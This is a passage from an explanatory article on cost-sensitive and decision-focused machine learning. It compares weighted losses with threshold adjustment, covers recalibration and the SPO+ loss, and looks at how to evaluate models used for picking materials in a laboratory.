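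Training follows the slope of the loss, so a nearly flat loss gives it little direction. Autor and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by the same number would not help in practice, because engineers would offset the change by adjusting the training step size.

The weighted loss arguably shouldn't reward a model for distinguishing patients at 25% risk from patients at 75%, because with a threshold of 1% both get the alarm. The distinctions that matter are near 1%, and there the weighted loss can give a larger reward than the unweighted loss. If a group at 1% splits into halves at 0% and 2%, the average loss falls by 0.0087 with the weights and by 0.0070 without them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is higher at extreme probabilities, and that weights might be ideal where the first stages of learning are very easy.

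The theory alone therefore doesn't settle which method is better. A network probably has to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, and the patterns that separate 25% from 75% may also help to separate 0.5% from 3%. If so, a loss that gives little reward for learning the coarse distinctions will also slow down learning of the fine ones. Whether this happens in a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

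### The X-ray and photograph experiments

Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer neural network to classify chest X-rays, using 91,324 images that each had a single label (one disease or no finding). They also trained an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In most tests they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained five models with these weights and five without, and applied the weighted-prediction formula to the unweighted models afterwards.

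They compared the results on two measures. The first was weighted loss, which cost-weighted training minimises, so cost-weighted training should have had the advantage there. The second was classification utility, which credits each correct answer with the weight of its class. The table gives averages over five runs. In the "all diseases" row, they weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency.

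| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, cost-weighted training | Weighted loss, after-training adjustment | Utility, cost-weighted training | Utility, after-training adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
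| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

After-training adjustment had a lower weighted loss than cost-weighted training in every row. In every row except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of cost-weighted training. The adjustment formula had already removed any difference in how the models' outputs reflected what they had learned, so this is strong evidence that the weights had made the models learn less.

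The evidence that cost-weighted training improves utility is weaker. Average utility did not improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and it rose by only 0.001 for cats, though for cardiomegaly both the best and the worst run were slightly better with cost-weighted training. Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences in utility, because a better probability estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the cut-off.

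Pneumonia showed the largest gain in utility, about 6%, but it was the rarest disease, at 0.3% of the training images. At that rate, the test set would contain about 55 cases. Each case counts 99 times as much as an image without pneumonia, so a few patients could account for much of the gain.

The team also judged each run at the point in training where it did best on the test images. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because a hospital would have to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results.

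The unweighted pneumonia models did significantly worse than the models trained with weights when the team didn't adjust their predictions, so an engineer who drops the weights and forgets to change the decision rule will end up with the worst of the three systems.

An earlier experiment suggests that the harm from weighting can be tiny. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) trained a similar network on the simpler question of whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. They trained it 400 times with each set of weights and averaged the predictions. The unweighted scores were close to calibrated, and the weighted scores were inflated almost exactly as the formula predicts.

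They then judged the models by a loss that gave cases of pneumonia 99 times the weight of cases without it. The model trained with those weights had a loss of 0.01370, and one trained with a ratio of only 7 to 3 had a loss of 0.01365. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but it was less than half a percent, compared with 7% in the later pneumonia experiment. Autor and colleagues think that the harm grows with the number of classes. Averaging hundreds of models may also have reduced the harm.

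### Gans's conditions

Experiments on X-rays and photographs cannot show what will happen with alloys or truck faults. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when after-training adjustment is certain to be at least as good, whatever decision the predictions are for. The answer is a theorem about predictions with two possible outcomes, and it needs three assumptions about training:

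- Training behaves as if more informative predictions came at a cost, which it balances against a lower loss. The cost stands for limited data, limited model size, and techniques such as stopping early to prevent overfitting.
- Adding weights makes extra information less valuable, in the sense that it lowers the loss by less.
- The two trained models are comparable. After calibration, one model's predictions must be a more spread-out version of the other's, with the same average.

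Under these assumptions, cost-weighted training pulls the calibrated predictions towards their average. Spread-out predictions are never worse for someone who uses them correctly, because they allow different actions for different cases.

Suppose the invented laboratory receives a batch of 200 candidates, of which 4% are good. An unweighted model splits them into 100 candidates at 1% and 100 at 7%. The laboratory tests the second group, finds seven good materials, and makes $40,000. A weighted model learns less. After its outputs are converted back to probabilities, it splits the batch into 100 candidates at 3.5% and 100 at 4.5%. Both groups are below the 5% threshold, so the laboratory tests nothing and earns nothing. A lower threshold would not help, because testing the group at 4.5% would lose $10,000.

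The theorem also covers decisions nobody has thought of yet. If the price of a good material fell to $10,000, the laboratory could raise its threshold to 10% and keep the same model.

The second assumption depends on how the engineer scales the weights. Weights of 99 and 1 lead to the same best predictions as weights of 0.99 and 0.01, because their ratio is the same. But Gans shows that weighted log loss is certain to meet the assumption only if neither weight is greater than one. Larger weights increase the loss relative to the cost of learning, so a weighted model could in principle learn more than an unweighted one.

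This matters for the CIFAR experiments of Autor and colleagues, who scaled their class weights to average one, so the emphasised class has a weight well above one. For two classes with weights of 1.98 and 0.02, Gans's formula implies that the weighted loss rewards fine distinctions more strongly below 1% and less strongly above it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the experimental results, although its mechanism may still explain them.

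Another result in the same paper reverses the advice. The theorem assumes that users can apply the right threshold without effort, and many cannot. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities and often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgement. If probabilities are tiring to use, people may do better with a cruder score. In Gans's model, cost-weighted training is better when the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses, or when users would ignore the more informative tool.

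However, the reversal depends on users having to use the model's output unchanged. Gans notes that a designer can often keep the unweighted model and show people a recommendation or a few risk bands instead. For pneumonia, the computer could apply the 1% threshold itself and display "order further checks". Even if hospital software has a fixed cut-off of 50%, the engineer need not train with weights, because the formula can convert a score of 3% into 75% before it reaches the software.

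### Evidence in favour of weighting

The best-known savings from asymmetric losses come from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study of chip inspection, *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions* (Barnes and Henn, 2023). Barnes and Henn wanted to detect defects in chip patterns, where passing a defective pattern costs more than rejecting a good one. Chip makers do not publish these costs, so Barnes and Henn tried a wide range of cost ratios and cut-offs. They used public datasets instead of factory images.

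In one comparison, with cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5 and a cost ratio above 64, neural networks trained with asymmetric focal losses had a total cost of errors 15% to 40% lower than networks trained with weighted log loss.

This is a large saving, but it does not contradict the X-ray experiments. At a cost ratio of 64, the right cut-off for a calibrated model is 1/65, or about 0.015. The savings appeared at cut-offs at least 13 times as high, where a calibrated model would miss many defects. The comparison was also between two kinds of asymmetric training, so it does not show that the focal loss would beat an unweighted model with a cut-off of 0.015. It does show that a factory with a fixed cut-off of 0.3 should consider a focal loss.

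Focal losses also differ from fixed class weights. For chest X-rays, *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* uses a related loss that is an established choice when some diseases are rare. For a negative case, it subtracts 0.05 from the predicted probability and multiplies the loss by the fourth power of the result. A healthy X-ray with a prediction of 15% gets a multiplier of 0.0001, and one with a prediction of 95% gets about 0.66. Training therefore concentrates on healthy X-rays to which the model assigns a high probability of disease. Fixed weights treat all healthy X-rays alike, so the experiments of Autor and colleagues provide little evidence about losses of this kind.

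A limit on the number of actions can also favour accounting for that limit during training. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies classifiers that may flag only a fixed share of cases, much as the laboratory can test only 200 candidates. One of its methods scores each case from the k most similar known cases. Choosing k with the limit in mind gave better results than choosing k first and applying the limit afterwards, at every degree of class imbalance tested. But the study proves that the two approaches coincide if the score is fixed in advance. The gain came from tuning the model to perform well under the limit. An engineer can do that without weighting the loss, by training several models and keeping the one that finds the most good materials in its top 200.

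The case for weighting is stronger when a model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose the laboratory has three groups of 100 candidates, of which 2%, 9% and 25% are good, and a model that can report only two different numbers, so it has to merge two of the groups. Ordinary log loss is lowest if the model merges the first two and reports 5.5% for both. All three groups are then above the 5% threshold, so the laboratory tests all 300 candidates and makes $420,000. With weights of 19 and 1, the loss is lowest if the model merges the last two groups instead. The laboratory then tests only those 200 candidates and makes $480,000.

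In this example, weighting makes the model use its limited flexibility on the distinction that affects the decision. It also breaks Gans's third assumption, because the weighted and unweighted models each separate groups that the other merges, so neither set of predictions is a more spread-out version of the other. This problem is more likely with short decision trees and formulas with few inputs than with a 121-layer network. The same reasoning motivates losses built from a whole downstream optimisation problem, which go further than a weight for each class.

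The results may therefore conflict for at least three reasons: the studies used different cut-offs, different kinds of asymmetric loss, and models of different flexibility. No experiment has varied all three on the same data, so how much each contributes is unclear. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded that including the costs somewhere in the decision matters more than whether they are included during training or afterwards.

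### When the probabilities are wrong

After-training adjustment relies on accurate probabilities. If an overconfident model gives a 0.5% risk of pneumonia to patients of whom 3% have it, they all fall below the 1% threshold and are sent home. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when probabilities are poorly calibrated. A proper loss does not prevent this by itself, since a network can have a low loss on its training examples and still be overconfident about new ones. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, modern neural networks and tree ensembles are often miscalibrated unless corrected.

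The usual correction is recalibration, in which engineers compare the model's scores with actual outcomes on examples kept out of training, then fit a curve that converts scores into frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither can reverse the order of two cases, so recalibration can't recover a distinction the model never learned.

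*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested resampling on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Resampling is an alternative to weighting that changes the training data, for example by adding artificial examples of the rare class. It made the models' probabilities significantly worse, and one recalibration step removed about 66% of the calibration error. But in a check on one resampling method, the recalibrated model still ranked cases less well than a model trained on the original data. It scored a random positive case above a random negative one about 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the other model.

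Class weights barely affected calibration in the same study, even though they strongly distort a perfectly trained model's predicted probabilities. This is possibly because deep trees often end in leaves containing examples of only one class, and such a leaf gives the same prediction whatever the weights. The weighted-prediction formula would then overcorrect, so engineers should check the scores against real outcomes before using it.

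Recalibration can also help models whose training already emphasises the important cases. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) studies predictions of whether, and by how much, a quantity will exceed a threshold. It compares versions of the same small network trained with three different losses, two of which emphasised the threshold. Recalibration reduced the average calibration error at the threshold for all three, though it did not improve every overall score. An engineer can therefore combine the two methods, as long as the costs of errors are counted only once in the final decision.

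### Choosing between them

For most projects, an unweighted model with a cost threshold is the sensible starting point. The threshold is easy to change when the costs of errors change, and this approach did at least as well on average as a weighted model in the X-ray and photograph experiments. The following procedure tests whether a particular project is an exception.

1. Estimate both costs as ranges and work out the threshold at each end. If a missed fault costs between 250 and 500 and a false alarm costs 10, the threshold is between about 2% and 4%.
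2. Train a model with an unweighted proper loss. Log loss is a good default, since under Gans's conditions, and with the scale of the losses fixed, it gives predictions at least as informative as squared error does.
3. Recalibrate on examples kept out of training, and check the result near the threshold. This may take a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, about 10 will have pneumonia, but chance alone could easily make it 4 or 16.
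4. Train a second model with weights in the ratio of the costs, and with a focal loss if the rare class is hard to recognise. Recalibrate it too and apply the same cost threshold, or use a cut-off of 50% if its scores follow the formula.
5. Add up the total cost of each model's errors on the same unseen examples, over several training runs. Include the cost of acting on every case and of acting on none. Decision curve analysis, which *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* borrows from medicine, makes this comparison over a range of thresholds.

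If the two models differ no more than separate training runs do, the engineer should keep the unweighted one. If the weighted model's errors clearly cost less across the plausible range of costs, it is the better choice, even though the team may have to retrain it when the costs change.

Some mistakes show up after deployment. The average of calibrated predictions matches the share of positive cases, so if 1% of patients have pneumonia and the average score is 30%, somebody is probably reading weighted scores as probabilities. If the system raises the alarm for almost everyone, somebody may have applied the costs twice, once in training and again in the threshold. If it almost never raises the alarm, the threshold may still be at 50%, or the model may have learned too little to score any case above the correct threshold.

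The cases just above the threshold are especially informative. About one in 18 of the laboratory's candidates with scores between 5% and 6% should turn out to be good. If only one in 50 does, the laboratory is losing money on them and should recalibrate the model before paying for more tests.

Gans also suggests a way to check whether weighting has made a model learn less. The engineer calibrates both models and picks a series of cut-offs. For each cut-off, the engineer averages the amount by which each model's predictions exceed it, counting predictions below it as zero. If the unweighted model has the higher average at every cut-off, its predictions are more spread out, which is consistent with the theorem. If the weighted model has the higher average at some cut-offs, the theorem's explanation does not fit the project, and the engineer should rely on the comparison of total costs.

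## Training a model for the decision it feeds

A cost threshold is applied to each case separately. A delivery company cannot choose roads this way, because whether a van should take one road depends on how long the others take. Instead, the company predicts a travel time for every road and passes the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the best plan that meets the constraints. This method is called predict-then-optimise, and companies also use it to order stock, schedule machines and choose investments. The invented laboratory uses a very simple version when it picks 200 candidates out of 10,000.

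Engineers usually train the model on squared error or a similar loss and ignore the solver until training is over. This is called prediction-focused training. In decision-focused training, the loss is the extra cost of the plan the solver makes from the predictions. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gave this loss its standard form.

### Decision loss

Write c for the list of true costs, one for each road, and ĉ for the list of predicted costs. Write w(ĉ) for the plan that the solver returns when it receives ĉ. A plan is also a list, with a 1 for each road the van uses and a 0 for each road it does not. The product c · w multiplies each cost by the matching entry in the plan and adds up the results, which gives the plan's total cost. Then

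decision loss = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

The first term is the true cost of the plan chosen from the predictions. The second is the true cost of the best plan, which the company could have chosen only if it had known c. The difference, also called regret, is never negative and is in the same units as the costs, such as hours or dollars.

Suppose a van can take one of two routes. The first always costs 1.0, and the second will cost 1.2 today. If the model predicts 0.9 for the second route, its squared error is 0.09, but the solver picks the second route and the company pays 0.2 more than necessary. If the model predicts 2.2, its squared error is 1.00, about eleven times as large, but the solver picks the first route and the company pays nothing extra.

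A perfect prediction has zero regret, and small errors can cause only limited regret. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves that regret is at most the prediction error on the options where the chosen plan and the best plan differ. Here that error is 0.3 and the regret is 0.2. A large error can still produce zero regret, as the prediction of 2.2 does.

Decision loss is hard to train on but easy to use as an evaluation metric. An engineer who has the true costs for some past days can run the solver twice for each day, once with the predictions and once with the true values, and compare what the two plans would have actually cost. The difference shows how much the model's errors add to the cost, and the engineer can measure it before changing how the model is trained.

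### When an accurate average is enough

Suppose the second route's travel time is 0.8 on nine days in ten and 3.0 on the other, when there is an accident, and nothing in the data helps to predict accidents. Its average travel time is 1.02, so the company should always take the first route, even though the second is usually faster. The solver needs only the average to reach this decision.

When the total cost is the sum of the costs being predicted, each multiplied by an entry of the plan, the best prediction is the conditional mean, which is the average cost given the model's inputs. This is because the company fixes the plan w before it learns the costs c, so the average of c · w is the average of c, multiplied by w. Squared error also leads a model towards the mean, so a model that minimised it perfectly would minimise the expected decision loss too.

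Even this ideal model has an average regret of 0.18, because the first route is 0.2 worse than the second on the nine good days. Avoiding that regret would require forecasting accidents. Engineers should therefore compare a model's regret with that of other models or the current way of planning, not with zero.

The mean can be the wrong prediction when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Suppose a shop pays $3 for each loaf it orders, loses $10 for each customer it cannot serve, and throws away unsold bread. Demand is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 loaves.

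| Loaves ordered | Cost of the order | Average customers turned away | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $240 | 24 | $480 |
| 100 | $300 | 12 | $420 |
| 120 | $360 | 4 | $400 |
| 140 | $420 | 0 | $420 |

The mean demand is 100 loaves, but the best order is 120. Even if a model predicts the mean perfectly, ordering that amount costs the shop $20 a day compared with ordering 120. As Liu explains, the shop should order enough to meet demand with probability (p − c) / p, where p is the cost of a lost sale and c is the cost of a loaf. Here that probability is 70%. An order of 100 meets demand on 60% of days and an order of 120 on 80%, so 120 is the smallest order that reaches 70%.

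The shop can train a model to predict this number directly. Ordering one loaf too few costs $7 (a lost $10 sale, less the $3 saved), and ordering one too many costs $3. A loss function of $7 per loaf underpredicted and $3 per loaf overpredicted is therefore exactly the shop's decision loss. It is also easy to train on, because the cost changes gradually with the order. Alternatively, the shop can predict the probability of each level of demand and calculate the order from those probabilities.

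With several products, there may be no single forecast of demand that leads to the best order, and Liu cites examples of this. The model then has to predict the possible demands and how likely each one is. Uncertain constraints cause a similar problem. A timetable based on average job lengths may appear to fit into the working day but overrun whenever a few jobs take longer than usual.

### When the model cannot represent the truth

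Even if squared error leads to the right prediction for a sum of costs, training on another loss can still help, because a real model can seldom match the conditional mean everywhere. When it can't, the loss function influences where the model is wrong, as with the laboratory's three groups of candidates in the previous section.

Suppose the cost of the second route depends on the weather, coded as 0 for dry, 1 for light rain and 2 for heavy rain. All three are equally common. The first route still costs 1.0. The model is a straight line, but the true costs do not lie on one.

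| Weather | True cost of second route | Line with the lowest squared error | Line chosen for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Light rain | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Heavy rain | 3.1 | 2.75 | 1.3 |

The line with the lowest average squared error, about 0.25, predicts 1.6 in light rain, so the solver picks the first route and wastes 0.1. The other line has an average squared error of about 1.17 but leads to the right route in all three kinds of weather. Its worst error is in heavy rain, where the second route is so slow that an underestimate of 1.8 doesn't change the solver's choice.

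An engineer could also solve this problem with a more flexible model, since one with a separate prediction for each kind of weather would get both the costs and the decisions right. But flexibility is not always enough in practice. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, a linear model trained for the decision did better than a random forest, a flexible tree ensemble, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

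When the model can represent the true relationship, the advantage tends to reverse. Liu explains that decision-focused training may then learn more slowly, because converting predictions into plans discards much of the information in the data. For example, squared error distinguishes predictions of 1.3 and 3.0, but both lead to the first route and so have the same decision loss. Ignoring that difference helps when the model has to be wrong somewhere, but it wastes data when the model could have learned the whole relationship.

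### Why decision loss is hard to train on

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to improve a model, but the slope of decision loss is zero almost everywhere. In the two-route example, the loss is 0.2 for every prediction below 1.0 and zero for every prediction above 1.0. The slope is zero at both 0.1 and 0.9, even though 0.9 is much closer to a prediction that would give the right decision. At 1.0 the loss jumps, so the slope is undefined.

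Larger problems behave the same way. The solver returns one of a limited number of plans, and a slight change in the predictions usually leaves the plan unchanged. Trying every possible set of parameters is impractical. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that yes-or-no classification, scored by the number of mistakes, is a special case of the training problem, and even that case can be infeasible to solve exactly on a large scale.

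The loss also has to handle ties. If a model predicts a cost of zero for every road, all plans look equally good. Scoring the model on the tied plan with the lowest true cost would give it a perfect score even if it had learned nothing, so Elmachtoub and Grigas use the tied plan with the highest true cost.

### The SPO+ loss

"Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" introduces a surrogate loss, SPO+, that is easier to minimise than the decision loss and never lower than it. The derivation uses z(c), the lowest total cost of any plan when the costs are c, and has three steps.

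1. Replace the solver's choice with a penalty. Instead of considering only the plan that looks cheapest under the predictions, consider every allowed plan w, but subtract α times its predicted cost. This gives max[ c · w − α ĉ · w ] + α z(ĉ) − z(c), where the maximum is over all allowed plans. If α is large enough, only plans that look cheapest can win, and the formula equals the decision loss. (For some problems with curved constraints, it only approaches the decision loss as α grows.)
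2. Fix α at 2. The formula may now be higher than the decision loss, but there is no longer a separate α to find for each example.
3. Replace z(ĉ), the lowest predicted cost of any plan, with ĉ · w(c), the predicted cost of the plan that is truly best. This can only raise the formula. It also makes the loss convex, which means that it has no valleys for training to get stuck in apart from the lowest one.

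The result is

SPO+ loss = max[ (c − 2ĉ) · w ] + 2ĉ · w(c) − z(c)

In the two-route example, let p be the predicted cost of the second route. The bracket is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1 for the first route and 1.2 − 2p for the second. The remaining terms add up to 2.0 − 1.0 = 1. The SPO+ loss is therefore the larger of 2.2 − 2p and zero.

| Predicted cost of second route | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
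|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The SPO+ loss now has a slope of −2 for every prediction below 1.1, so training raises those predictions until they reach 1.1. Stopping slightly above 1.0 leaves a safety margin. Unlike squared error, SPO+ does not pull the harmless prediction of 2.2 back towards 1.2.

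To find the slope for a larger problem, the computer runs the solver on the costs 2ĉ − c and calculates

2 × [ w(c) − w(2ĉ − c) ]

With a prediction of 0.9, the costs passed to the solver are 1.0 and 0.6, so it picks the second route. The formula then gives 2 for the first route and −2 for the second. Training lowers the predicted cost of the first route and raises that of the second until the solver picks the correct route with some margin.

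The table also shows that a prediction of 0.5 has three times the SPO+ loss of a prediction of 0.9, even though the resulting decision is no worse. This is a weakness because, if a model cannot get every case right, training may focus on cases with large errors when it could have corrected more decisions elsewhere.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the expected decision loss if the model can be any function and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Travel times may not be symmetric, since a traffic jam can lengthen a trip by much more than an empty road can shorten it. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) shows how an SPO+ loss close to its minimum guarantees a decision loss close to its minimum.

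These guarantees are not a strong reason to prefer SPO+. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) points out that squared error has a guarantee of the same kind. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) adds that existing guarantees in this field assume the model can represent the truth, which is the case where decision-focused training helps least. It proposes losses with guarantees for models too simple to represent the truth, although minimising these losses can be very slow in the worst case.

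### Perturbed and learned losses

Another approach is to smooth the jump in the loss by adding random noise to the predictions, running the solver many times and averaging the results. In the two-route example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A prediction of 0.9 then leads to the wrong route 84% of the time, for an average regret of 0.168. A prediction of 0.95 does so 69% of the time, for an average regret of 0.138, so the loss now has a slope. If there is too much noise, the average no longer reflects the decision the solver would make without it, and if there is too little, the estimated slope is unreliable.

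A related method needs only one extra run of the solver. It adds δ times the true costs to the predicted costs and checks whether the plan changes. With a prediction of 0.9 and δ = 1, the costs become 2.0 and 2.1, so the solver switches to the first route. The switch determines which predictions to raise and which to lower. With δ = 0.3, the plan stays the same, so this example does not update the model.

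Engineers can also learn a loss from experiments on the solver. They slightly alter the true values that the model should predict for a training example in many ways, treat each altered version as a prediction, and measure the regret of the solver's resulting decision. They then fit a smooth function to these measurements and train the model on that function. This takes many solver runs before training but none during it.

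*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) starts from squared error. Its method computes the usual gradient and removes the parts of the error that don't affect the decision.

Nearly all decision-focused methods minimise average regret, which may not be what a company wants. A courier might accept many five-minute delays to avoid one that lasts all day. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a model to reduce average regret over only the worst cases.

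### What the comparisons show

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*. They tested ten decision-focused methods and a prediction-focused baseline on seven tasks, with ten runs of each. They chose the settings for every method, including the baseline, by regret on validation data.

| Task | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
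| Shortest path on a 5 × 5 grid | Costs of 40 road segments | Baseline best when the truth is linear; nine of ten methods beat it when the truth is most nonlinear |
| Investment portfolio | Returns of assets | SPO+ slightly better than the baseline unless the truth is linear; four other methods worse |
| Routes across computer-game maps | Cost of crossing each square, from an image | All eight methods tested beat the baseline |
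| Scheduling jobs on machines | Irish electricity prices | SPO+ among the best five; two methods that learn to rank plans worse than the baseline |
| Filling a knapsack of limited capacity | Values of 48 items | SPO+ and four other methods beat the baseline at all three capacities |
| Matching scientific articles | Whether one article cites another | Regret above 80% for every method; SPO+ clearly beat the baseline in one setting of three |
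| Selecting the top items from a list | Scores of 25 to 100 items | No baseline; most methods similar |

No method was best in every test, but SPO+ was the most consistent. The grid results fit Liu's account closely. When the true relationship was linear, the linear model could represent it, and squared error gave the lowest regret. As the relationship became more curved, the squared-error baseline fell behind.

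Decision-focused training may not win as often in industry. Five of the six tasks with a baseline used either a linear model or, for the articles, a small neural network. In the grid task, the researchers deliberately chose a simple model so that its predictions would be imperfect. The game maps are better evidence that the advantage can persist with flexible models, because that task used a deep image network. The baseline fell further behind as the maps grew, because routes were longer and the same level of error had more chances to change the plan.

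On the scheduling task, training with SPO+ and three of the other methods took almost 100 times as long as the baseline, because the solver had to run for every training example. Methods that stored old plans and ran the solver on only 5% of examples were much faster, and one of them had regret about as low as SPO+'s on most tasks.

Decision-focused training can also lose its advantage when data is scarce. Mandi and colleagues describe a delivery project in which it offered no benefit. The project's researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

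*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compares training on the prediction loss, training on the decision loss, and a mixture of the two. At each step, the mixture finds the direction that would reduce each loss and moves the parameters in the direction halfway between them. The table gives regret as a share of the worst case, so lower is better.

| Task | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Halfway between |
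|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 ± 0.318 | 0.190 ± 0.301 | 0.066 ± 0.047 |
| Knapsack, different weights | 0.360 ± 0.265 | 0.330 ± 0.262 | 0.201 ± 0.128 |
| Advertising budget | 0.425 ± 0.236 | 0.163 ± 0.163 | 0.102 ± 0.073 |
| Advertising budget with 500 random distractors | 0.577 ± 0.044 | 0.387 ± 0.136 | 0.278 ± 0.071 |
| Investment portfolio | 0.515 ± 0.012 | 0.517 ± 0.017 | 0.504 ± 0.011 |

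Jeon and colleagues label the figures after ± as standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations, because ten scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard error as large as 0.318. If so, decision loss clearly beat prediction loss on the two advertising tasks, and the differences on the other three tasks could be due to chance.

The mixture had the lowest average of the three on every task. One reason may be that decision loss gives weak guidance by itself. On the advertising task, its gradient was often about 100 times smaller than that of the prediction loss, and the two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions. Adding the losses can therefore let the prediction loss dominate.

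Other recent work supports the idea that decision-focused training helps more when the model is too simple for the data. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) keeps a linear model while gradually changing the true relationship from linear to nonlinear. Decision-focused training becomes competitive once the model no longer fits. Researchers still test new methods mostly on simple models. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) compares its method with SPO+ and others on routing, knapsack and portfolio problems, again with linear predictors. More tests with the large, flexible models that companies might otherwise use would be especially useful.

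### When the decision changes

The most serious practical objection is that a model trained for one decision may be useless for the next. In the weather example, suppose a new toll raises the cost of the first route from 1.0 to 2.0. The second route is still better in dry weather and light rain, and worse in heavy rain, when it costs 3.1. The line with the lowest squared error predicts 2.75 in heavy rain and gives the right route in all weather. The line chosen for the old decision predicts 1.3 in heavy rain, so the solver picks the second route and wastes 1.1 on each of those trips. Before the toll, that line had saved only 0.1 on each trip in light rain.

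The predictions may also be useless for anything except choosing a plan. Doubling every predicted travel time changes neither the plan nor the decision loss, so a model trained on decision loss alone could predict 40 minutes for every 20-minute trip. The vans would still take the right roads, but the company could not tell customers when to expect them.

This is a good reason to prefer prediction-focused training when several departments use the same forecasts or when costs change often. It was also a reason to keep the costs of errors out of training in the previous section. It matters less for a decision that stays the same for years. A company can also retrain when the decision changes, if it has kept the data and has enough computing power for the solver runs.

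Many real decisions change a little every day. A courier has new addresses each morning, while the grid benchmark always used the same start and finish. In a 2023 study cited in the survey by Mandi and colleagues, Tang and Khalil trained one model for several decisions at once and found this especially helpful when data were scarce. But their method did not train the model to handle new decisions, which the survey lists as an open problem.

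Mixing the prediction loss with the decision loss may offer some protection, because the prediction loss keeps the forecasts closer to the true costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggested a mixture for this purpose after finding that lines fitted to the decision alone looked nothing like the data. Jeon and colleagues tested their mixtures only on the decisions the models were trained for, so it is unclear how much protection a mixture gives.

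Before choosing between a decision-focused and a prediction-focused model, a company can test how each performs when the decision problem changes. It takes each model's predictions for past days, changes the toll or the list of addresses in the solver, and recalculates the regret. If the decision-focused model has lower regret with the current toll and addresses but much higher regret under changes that are likely within a year, the company should keep the prediction-focused model or budget for retraining.

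## Testing a model for laboratory discovery

The invented laboratory picks 200 of 10,000 candidates and never acts on the predictions for the other 9,800. A common score for a model that predicts a quantity is its mean absolute error, the average size of its misses. This score weights all 10,000 predictions equally, so the 200 that the laboratory acts on carry only 2% of the weight. A model can therefore improve its score by predicting the unused candidates more accurately, even while it gets worse at choosing which materials to make.

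### Four materials

Suppose a laboratory wants stable crystals, which have no tendency to break down into other materials. A crystal is stable if its stability value, measured in electronvolts per atom, is zero or below. Two models predict this value for four crystals, and the laboratory tests every crystal with a prediction of zero or below.

| Material | True value | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
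|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.0225 | 0.1075 |

Model B's average error is almost five times as large as Model A's. But with Model A the laboratory tests materials 2 and 3, which both fail, and skips material 1, the only stable one. With Model B it tests only material 1.

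About 70% of Model B's total error comes from material 4, where it predicts 0.60 instead of 0.30. That miss is harmless because both numbers are far above zero. Model A's errors are small, but materials 1 and 2 are so close to zero that an average-sized error can put them on the wrong side.

Changing the cut-off would not fix Model A, because it ranks the stable material third and the laboratory would have to test three materials to find it. Model B's main fault is much easier to fix. Halving all its predictions would reduce its average error to about 0.009, well below Model A's, and the laboratory would still test only material 1. Average error combines mistakes of scale, which are often harmless and easy to correct, with mistakes of order, which are usually harmful and hard to correct.

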